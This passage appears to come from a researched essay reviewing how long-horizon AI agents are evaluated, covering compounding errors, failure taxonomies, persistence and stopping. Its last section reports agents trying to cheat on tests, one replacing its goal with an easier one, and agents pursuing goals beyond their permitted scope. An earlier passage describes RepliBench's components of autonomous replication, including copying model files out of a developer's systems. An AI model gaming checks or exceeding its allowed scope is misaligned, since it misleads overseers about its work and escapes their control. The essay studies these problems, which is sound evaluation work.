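GPT-5.5 did far worse on later bugs when it worked from its own code than from correct code, but surprisingly it completed almost as many whole chains (last column). Across all the models, agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they worked from correct code and 17.0% when they worked from their own. The 20.0% is effectively the prediction from separate stages, since each of those bugs had a correct starting point. The residual is therefore ln(20/17), or about 0.16, which is close to zero.

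Whole-chain success matters for predicting success on a whole task from success on its parts, and it helps explain the drop in accuracy per bug. Jin and colleagues consider it less informative because one missed bug is enough to fail the chain. GPT-5.5 solved the third and last bug in about 28% of chains and every bug in about 23%, so roughly four-fifths of its successes on the third bug came in chains without a failure. It rarely solved the last bug after an early failure. These later failures greatly lower the average accuracy per bug but don't affect whole-chain success, since the chain has already failed. Some of the effect may come from the scoring, because a test that passes only after the first fix may also have to pass after the second.

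The main result is therefore good evidence that agents do badly when they build on their own faulty work, but much weaker evidence that successful stages combine worse than expected.

The remaining gap of 0.16 is only approximate. The correct code contains the project's own fixes, which may differ from an equally valid fix by the agent. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code, which could favour the correct-code condition. Errors from faulty tests could easily be larger than the gap. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 32.4% of verdicts from tests inherited from old code changes, but with only 1.4% from tests written for the benchmark.

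Jin and colleagues measured the damage from earlier work more directly by taking later bugs that agents had failed when starting from their own code and checking whether the same systems had solved them from correct code. In the basic configuration, which condenses nothing, there were 663 such failures, and the systems had solved 318 of those bugs (48%) from correct code. The researchers attribute all 318 failures to accumulated errors, but some must be due to chance, since an agent can solve a bug in one run and fail it in the next from identical code. Running every bug twice from correct code would show how often that happens.

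When the researchers could trace the damage to one shared file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little. In one case, an agent edited two files, while the project's own fix changed five. The agent may have lacked persistence, but the bug report had named only the two files it edited.

Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next only raised average accuracy from 36.5% to 36.9%, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main problem. GPT-5.5 was the exception and improved from 42.2% to 46.8%.

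The size of the fall per bug is uncertain. An appendix groups the bugs by the dataset they came from, and the gap between correct code and the agents' own code is between 2 and 10 points in every group. If those figures are right, the overall gap can't be 22 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger stages. It divided the work between releases of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a set of changes with a common purpose and affects 27 files on average. Agents scored more than 80% when they did each milestone separately, starting from the project's own code. When they had to keep building on code they had written themselves, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, scored 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

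These figures are not success rates. The score for each milestone combines recall, the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, roughly the share of affected tests that it fixed rather than broke:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that gets eight of ten new tests to pass but breaks 100 old ones has a recall of 80%, a precision of about 8% and a score of about 15%. Each milestone has an average of 6,218 old tests, so a single bad change can lower the score sharply. Agents completed far fewer milestones perfectly, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate at 13.37%.

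This is why a residual can't be calculated from the two headline numbers. If 80% were the success rate on each milestone, an agent would finish an average project of 14 milestones only about 4% of the time. The 38% is much higher because it averages partial credit over milestones instead of counting finished projects. A proper calculation would also have to account for the dependencies between milestones. Deng and colleagues inferred these largely from the history of the code, and an agent that chose a different but valid design might not have the same ones.

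Their more detailed results show that agents kept adding new features throughout the project but broke old ones faster than they repaired them. In the middle of a project, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they did the same milestone separately, apparently because they already knew the code. An advantage like this could make a residual negative. Near the end, some agents edited frantically while others gave up early. Testing an agent on separate milestones won't reveal whether its persistence changes over the course of a project.

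### The amount of work and the depth of dependence

The number of stages in a task doesn't show how strongly those stages depend on one another. Peng and colleagues compare 100 independent renamings with a database change that requires changes to the storage code, then the interface, and finally the programs that use it. The renamings involve more stages, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the other 99, while a mistake in the database change can ruin all the later stages.

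Work exposure is the number of stages a task requires, and dependency depth is the number of stages on its longest chain of dependence. If an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time, the product of those rates is 66%, whether or not the stages depend on one another. The effect of greater depth should therefore appear in the residual, which is the gap between this product and the success rate on full runs. An evaluator could test this by comparing shallow and deep tasks with the same number of stages and similar success rates on each stage.

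*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) also separates work from depth, but it defines depth by what the agent has to find out. Its tasks take place at the command line, where an agent can send many commands in one turn. Work is the number of operations needed by someone who already knows the state of the system, and the researchers estimate it from the length of a reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen one after another because the agent has to read each result before choosing its next commands.

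To estimate depth, they tell the agent how many turns it may use, from 1 up to 80, and look for the smallest limit at which either of two models succeeds. The two definitions of depth can give very different values. In one trial task, each of ten steps needs the answer to the previous step, so the dependency depth is ten. But a file describes all the steps from the start, and both models finished within three turns by writing a script.

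Huang and colleagues applied the method to 734 tasks from six datasets. Models could solve 296 of the tasks that other AI systems had generated, and 94% of those took three turns or fewer. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten took only one turn. An agent that sends all its commands at once sees no feedback, so tasks solved in one turn can't test whether it adapts to feedback, however many commands they require.

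On 105 tasks that people had written or reviewed, models also did worse on deeper tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.31 after the researchers accounted for the amount of work. The number of turns an agent took when turns were not limited had no clear relationship with difficulty once they accounted for depth. Tasks with a lot of both work and depth were clearly harder than the rest, but tasks with a lot of only one were not. The depth estimates depend on the models used, and a better model might find a shortcut.

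The researchers then built 105 deeper tasks, most of them with six segments, and none of the six models they tested completed half of them. The typical pass rate per segment was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Raising these rates to the sixth power gives 46% and 16%, almost exactly the shares of six-segment runs that the models completed (47% and 16%).

The segment rates come from the full runs, so they correspond to rᵢ rather than qᵢ, and their product has to match the result for the whole task. The match therefore doesn't show that success on the parts predicts success on the whole. A real test would start the agent separately at each segment. Running the reference solutions could provide the starting points, because it recreates the state at the end of every segment.

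### When nobody runs the whole task

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons not to test the whole task. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help, and a realistic full test could mean releasing such a system. RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead divides replication into components such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files out of a developer's systems, and setting up a copy that lasts. Evaluators score the components and infer from them how close a model is to doing the whole task.

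Without full runs, nobody can calculate the residual or know whether it is positive or negative. High scores on every component could overstate the danger if agents tend to fail when they combine the components, and low scores could understate it if a full run lets agents recover from failures or find another route.

### Disputes about the checkpoints

One objection to the residual is that evaluators can divide a task in many ways. If they don't divide it at all, the only stage is the whole task and the residual is zero by definition. Each division adds a checkpoint where the separate runs start fresh, so the choice can change the result considerably. Deng and colleagues compared two reasonable divisions of the same scikit-learn release. People had grouped the changes by purpose, while the researchers' software grouped them by which code depended on which and tended to split human milestones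 that covered several parts of the program.

Peng and colleagues accept that the residual is specific to a test procedure and isn't a fixed property of an agent. They want evaluators to publish the stages in advance, have experts review them, and repeat the calculation with several reasonable ways of dividing the task. A conclusion counts as robust only if the residual has the same sign every time. They say their case would be much weaker if the sign changed across acceptable procedures. This safeguard is sensible, but it checks only the sign of the residual and not its size, so residuals of 1.4 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another still wouldn't show that agents have twice as much trouble with the first.

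Another objection is that clean checkpoints can tell the agent what it would otherwise have to work out. Suppose that repairing the billing program also requires correcting the payment records, which the original request doesn't mention. In separate runs, the evaluator tells the agent to correct the records, and it succeeds 90% of the time. In full runs, it recognizes this need only 60% of the time, so with the same 90% success rate it passes that stage 54% of the time. This adds ln(0.90/0.54), or about 0.51, to the residual, even though the task's length didn't reduce the agent's performance. Separate runs may also get more time and more retries in total.

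Peng and colleagues want evaluators to record everything a checkpoint reveals, match the budgets where possible, and run the task both with a list of the stages and with only the goal. In the billing example, giving the agent the list at the start of the full run should remove the 0.51. The evaluator would then know that the agent had trouble planning the job.

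## Where agents fail in recorded long runs

Evaluators can also study transcripts of long runs that failed, which record every command the agent sent, every result it received and often some of its reasoning. By reading thousands of transcripts, they can count how often each kind of failure occurs. It is harder to tell which missing skill caused a failure, for example when an agent repeats a bad search forty times.

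*UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark whose heaviest setting averages more than 400 tool calls per run, lists the causes of failures separately from how they appear in the record. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which analyses 2,518 recorded runs, points out that one early error can affect many later steps, so a run may visibly fail long after the original error.

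### Seven kinds of failure

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce HORIZON, a benchmark for comparing agents' failures in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. They measure a task's length by H*, the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, even if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. They lengthen tasks that a model can already do, either by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one.

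They collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. The text names the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, although some captions name older ones. An AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories. The last column of this table is an interpretation and not part of the study:

| Category | Example | Closest skill |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The system refuses a command, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | Adaptability |
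| False assumption | The agent keeps using a database column that doesn't exist | Adaptability |
| History error accumulation | The agent repeats a click that has no effect | Adaptability |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | Dexterity, in part |
| Instruction | Told to use the bowl that doesn't match, the agent uses the one that does | None |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an earlier "new items only" rule that is still in its context | None |
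| Memory limitation | Earlier figures drop out of the context because the history is too long | None |

Persistence doesn't appear in the last column. Stopping too early can count as a false assumption or as a planning error, depending on which part of the definitions the judge applies. Planning errors include doing things in the wrong order, but also syntax errors and wrong command options, which are failures of dexterity. A high share of planning errors could mean that agents plan badly or that they carry out good plans badly.

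The share was high, at 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% with databases, 74.9% on websites and 36.7% in operating systems. But the set-up almost guarantees the robot figure. The agent writes its entire plan before the arms move and never sees the result, so it cannot adapt or give up halfway, and little besides the plan can go wrong.

The robot tasks also had the steepest decline. The GPT model's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. If each second-level task combined two like those in the first level, and success on one didn't affect the other, the second-level rate should have been about 86%. The gap between 86% and 41% would then be a clearly positive horizon residual, but it would reflect trouble writing long plans rather than trouble working for a long time.

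The operating-system tasks are more informative because both models attempted them and received feedback. Most of the GPT model's failures came from planning errors (57.7%) and memory limitations (24.6%), while most of the Claude model's came from environment errors (44.3%) and misread instructions (23.4%). This difference is some evidence that agents have different weaknesses, because if the models differed only in general ability, we might expect the weaker one to fail more often but in much the same ways. However, the two models may have failed on different tasks, and how much an agent can remember depends partly on its harness.

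A common-sense explanation of failure on long tasks is that agents lose track of what they are doing and don't adapt when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues partly agree, saying that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But their figures can't show such a shift, because they break failures down by domain and model, not by task length. Memory limitations made up only 2.2% of the Claude model's failures. The judge assigned 0.1% of the operating-system failures, about one run, to the category for mistakes that build up during a run, and none in the other domains. Either errors hardly ever compound, which would be surprising, or the judge usually gave such runs another label.

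One published example shows how arbitrary that choice can be. An agent has to find the total of a cancelled order in an online shop. It sees the total, $365.42, writes that it will report this after visiting the Video Games page, and keeps leaving for that page until it reaches the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues label this accumulated error, but they attribute the failure in a nearly identical excerpt, with the same order and detour, to the agent forgetting what it had seen. Neither explanation fits very well, because the agent had just written down the right number. It might have had a bad plan, and a test that counted actions would have rated it as very persistent.

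To check the judge, they compared its labels with a person's on 40 failed runs and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of runs on which the two agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If p<sub>e</sub> were 30%, a kappa of 0.84 would mean that the two agreed on 89% of the runs, with a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.70 to 0.98. Two human experts reached only 0.61, or 73% agreement on the same assumption. The judge agreed more with one person than the two experts did with each other, so it may have reproduced that person's reading of the categories. Even perfect agreement would show only that the labels are consistent, since two readers can agree on "planning error" for a run that would have succeeded with a better memory.

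### Stopping early and running out of time

Longer programming runs show persistence more clearly. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, such as building a C compiler, cloning the chat program Slack and rewriting the large Kubernetes system in another programming language. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had two to ten hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness tried every task five times, for 1,300 runs in all, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

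GPT-5.5 then read 746 of the failed runs, covering ten of the tasks. After excluding crashes and unclear cases, Desai and colleagues had 526 failures:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent tested its work poorly | 4.0% |

The low figure for stopping early depends on a rule for choosing between causes. When a run fits several categories, faulty code takes priority over stopping early, so an agent that gives up and leaves broken code may not be counted as stopping early. The figure for poor testing is even more sensitive to how the main cause is chosen. Poor testing was the main cause in 21 of the 526 failed runs (4%), but the judge found some weakness in testing in 524. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models being tested,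 and nobody compared its labels with those of a second judge.

Two of the individual runs look much like the earlier billing job, where the agent stopped at seven of nine tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler as final when it passed 778 of 780 visible tests, which Desai and colleagues call premature termination. In the other, the same model submitted a different program after its own tests showed 34,212 passes and no failures, but those tests missed cases that the official ones included. That agent had no reason to continue, so telling it to test against the specification would have been much more useful than telling it to keep going.

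Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, make it easier to see how far a run gets before it fails. They divide each of 46 command-line tasks into K subtasks and calculate a score

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

where r<sub>k</sub> is the result on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. A run passes if R is at least 0.95. Across 17 models, only 6.4% of runs passed, and the best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3%. But 62.8% earned partial credit, and 28.5% scored at least half the points without passing. Kimi K2.6 passed no task at all, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five of them.

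Of the runs that didn't pass, 79% reached the 90-minute limit and 19% ended because the agent stopped. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finishing a long job rather than getting individual steps right. That may be so, but they adjusted the tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro within 90 minutes, so the benchmark's design partly explains the frequent timeouts. The runs that timed out scored an average of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. Some of those agents may have needed another hour, and others may have been stuck. Rerunning a sample with a longer limit would show which.

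The partial scores are more useful for the 124 runs in which the agent chose to stop. Kimi K2.6 stopped with an average score of 0.11, which looks like giving up, while Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. In 14 runs an agent stopped with at least 0.75, and Li and colleagues call these "false finishes" because the agent apparently believed it was done. Half of them came from a single task, on which seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because so many models stopped at nearly the same score, the task probably has a requirement that is easy to miss. A persistence score based on that task would mostly measure whether a model noticed that requirement.

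### When a marker of failure isn't the cause

All 71 SWE-Marathon runs with condensed conversations failed. Other runs in the same harness succeeded 8.9% of the time. At that rate, 71 independent runs would all fail less than once in 700 times. The association between condensing and failure is therefore probably real, but that doesn't mean condensing the history caused the failures.

A harness condenses the conversation when it gets too long, and conversations get long when an agent is struggling. Three of the seven models in this harness had context windows of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the other four had windows of a million. Those three probably reached their limit sooner, and they may also have been weaker programmers. For either reason, condensed runs could succeed less often even if the summaries were perfect.

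An experiment can separate these explanations. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent has solved in all three attempts, and summarizes the history of a successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of the work. If the agent then fails, the task was probably not too hard for it. This measures how much a summary harms a run that was going well. A summary might help a struggling agent, since models that see fewer of their own mistakes sometimes make fewer new ones, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments.

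One SWE-Marathon run contained 877 identical tool calls in a row. With the Claude Code harness, the success rate fell from 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. Repetition wastes time, but agents also repeat calls when they are already stuck, so software that blocked repeated calls might save money without making many more runs succeed.

The recorded runs clearly show that more activity isn't the same as useful persistence. When runs are ranked by token use within each task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Token use also depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 typically used 4.8 million tokens per run in OpenAI's Codex harness and 0.4 million in the open-source Terminus 2.

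### Scoring the record by fixed rules

A different way to avoid a judge's opinion is to calculate skill scores directly from the record. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, did this for 756 runs lasting up to 12 hours. Seven models had to improve software, algorithms and AI models, and saved each version so that a program could score it. Three measures describe a run:

- *Solution framing* is how high the agent's best result gets, and how soon.
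- *Execution* is how reliably its changes produce a version that runs and is correct.
- *Feedback control* is how well it keeps its best result and recovers when a change makes things worse.

Execution is close to dexterity, and feedback control is close to adaptability. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same overall score (0.663 and 0.652) and identical framing scores, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). LongCat-2.0 ranked sixth of seven overall but first in feedback control. Unless these reversals are noise, a single general ability would not explain them. With three runs on each of 36 tasks, the larger gaps may well be real.

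The measures still overlap with persistence. When nothing gets worse during a run, feedback control depends only on whether the agent kept its best result, which is easy for an agent that makes few changes. One model kept 98.8% of its best score, the highest of the seven models, but was the worst at recovering from setbacks. It also made the fewest scored attempts (about 2.5 per run, compared with 16 for the most active model), so its caution would look like good feedback control. A fairer comparison would give every model the same setback and score only what the model does next.

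Any of the three skills can be the weakest, depending on the task. When programming graphics chips, models had the most trouble finding good ideas and making them work, but they rarely lost a good result. When developing AI models, they nearly always produced code that ran but often failed to keep their gains.

### The newest long runs

More recent models finish more of their work, but they still leave many tasks partly done. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% and had an average score of 77.4%. If a pass counts as 100%, its failed tasks averaged about 58%. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, and its failed tasks averaged about 53% by the same calculation. If Gemini's listed running time of nearly 157 hours covers the whole benchmark, it averaged about 77 minutes per task.

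Pass rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 73% on SWE-Marathon-Ext, a separate set of 12 tasks, but stayed below 30% on the original SWE-Marathon (Mercor, 2026). Each of the 12 tasks targets one hard requirement, such as scheduling across time zones. An agent may handle a single hard requirement in a large program and still fail when many have to work together.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with a 20-hour limit per task, the longest of any discussed here. Some of these tasks would take a person weeks, but the recorded runs last hours, so they can't show whether an agent would still behave the same way on its third day.

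### Why more persistence isn't always better

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and METR both reported cases of agents that kept pursuing a narrow goal beyond their permitted scope. A score that simply rewards continuing would count this behavior as a strength.

Something similar happened in one SWE-Marathon run, where Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that it couldn't do the job honestly, and then tried to pass the tests without doing it. According to the working definition, a persistent agent should stop once it has shown that the goal is out of reach. This agent instead replaced the goal with an easier one and carried on. Across all runs, 13.8% contained at least one such attempt, although none earned a passing score.

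The problem also occurs in ordinary deployments, where it can look harmless. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected from OpenClaw, an email-based agent system, neither of two agents had a rule for stopping, so they persisted in messaging each other indefinitely without achieving anything.

The definition of persistence therefore needs to count a goal as reachable only if the agent can reach it by permitted means. Once every permitted route has failed, reporting the failure is the correct result and should earn full marks. Tests that mix possible and impossible tasks already reward stopping, but they also need tasks that can be completed only by breaking a rule.

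Evaluators should also report stopping too early and going too far as separate figures, because one agent can do both. In the SWE-Marathon analysis, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness had the highest share of failures from stopping too early, at 15%, and attempts to cheat accounted for another 24%. In a single score, these could cancel out and make the agent look moderately persistent. Training it to continue longer might reduce early stopping but increase cheating.
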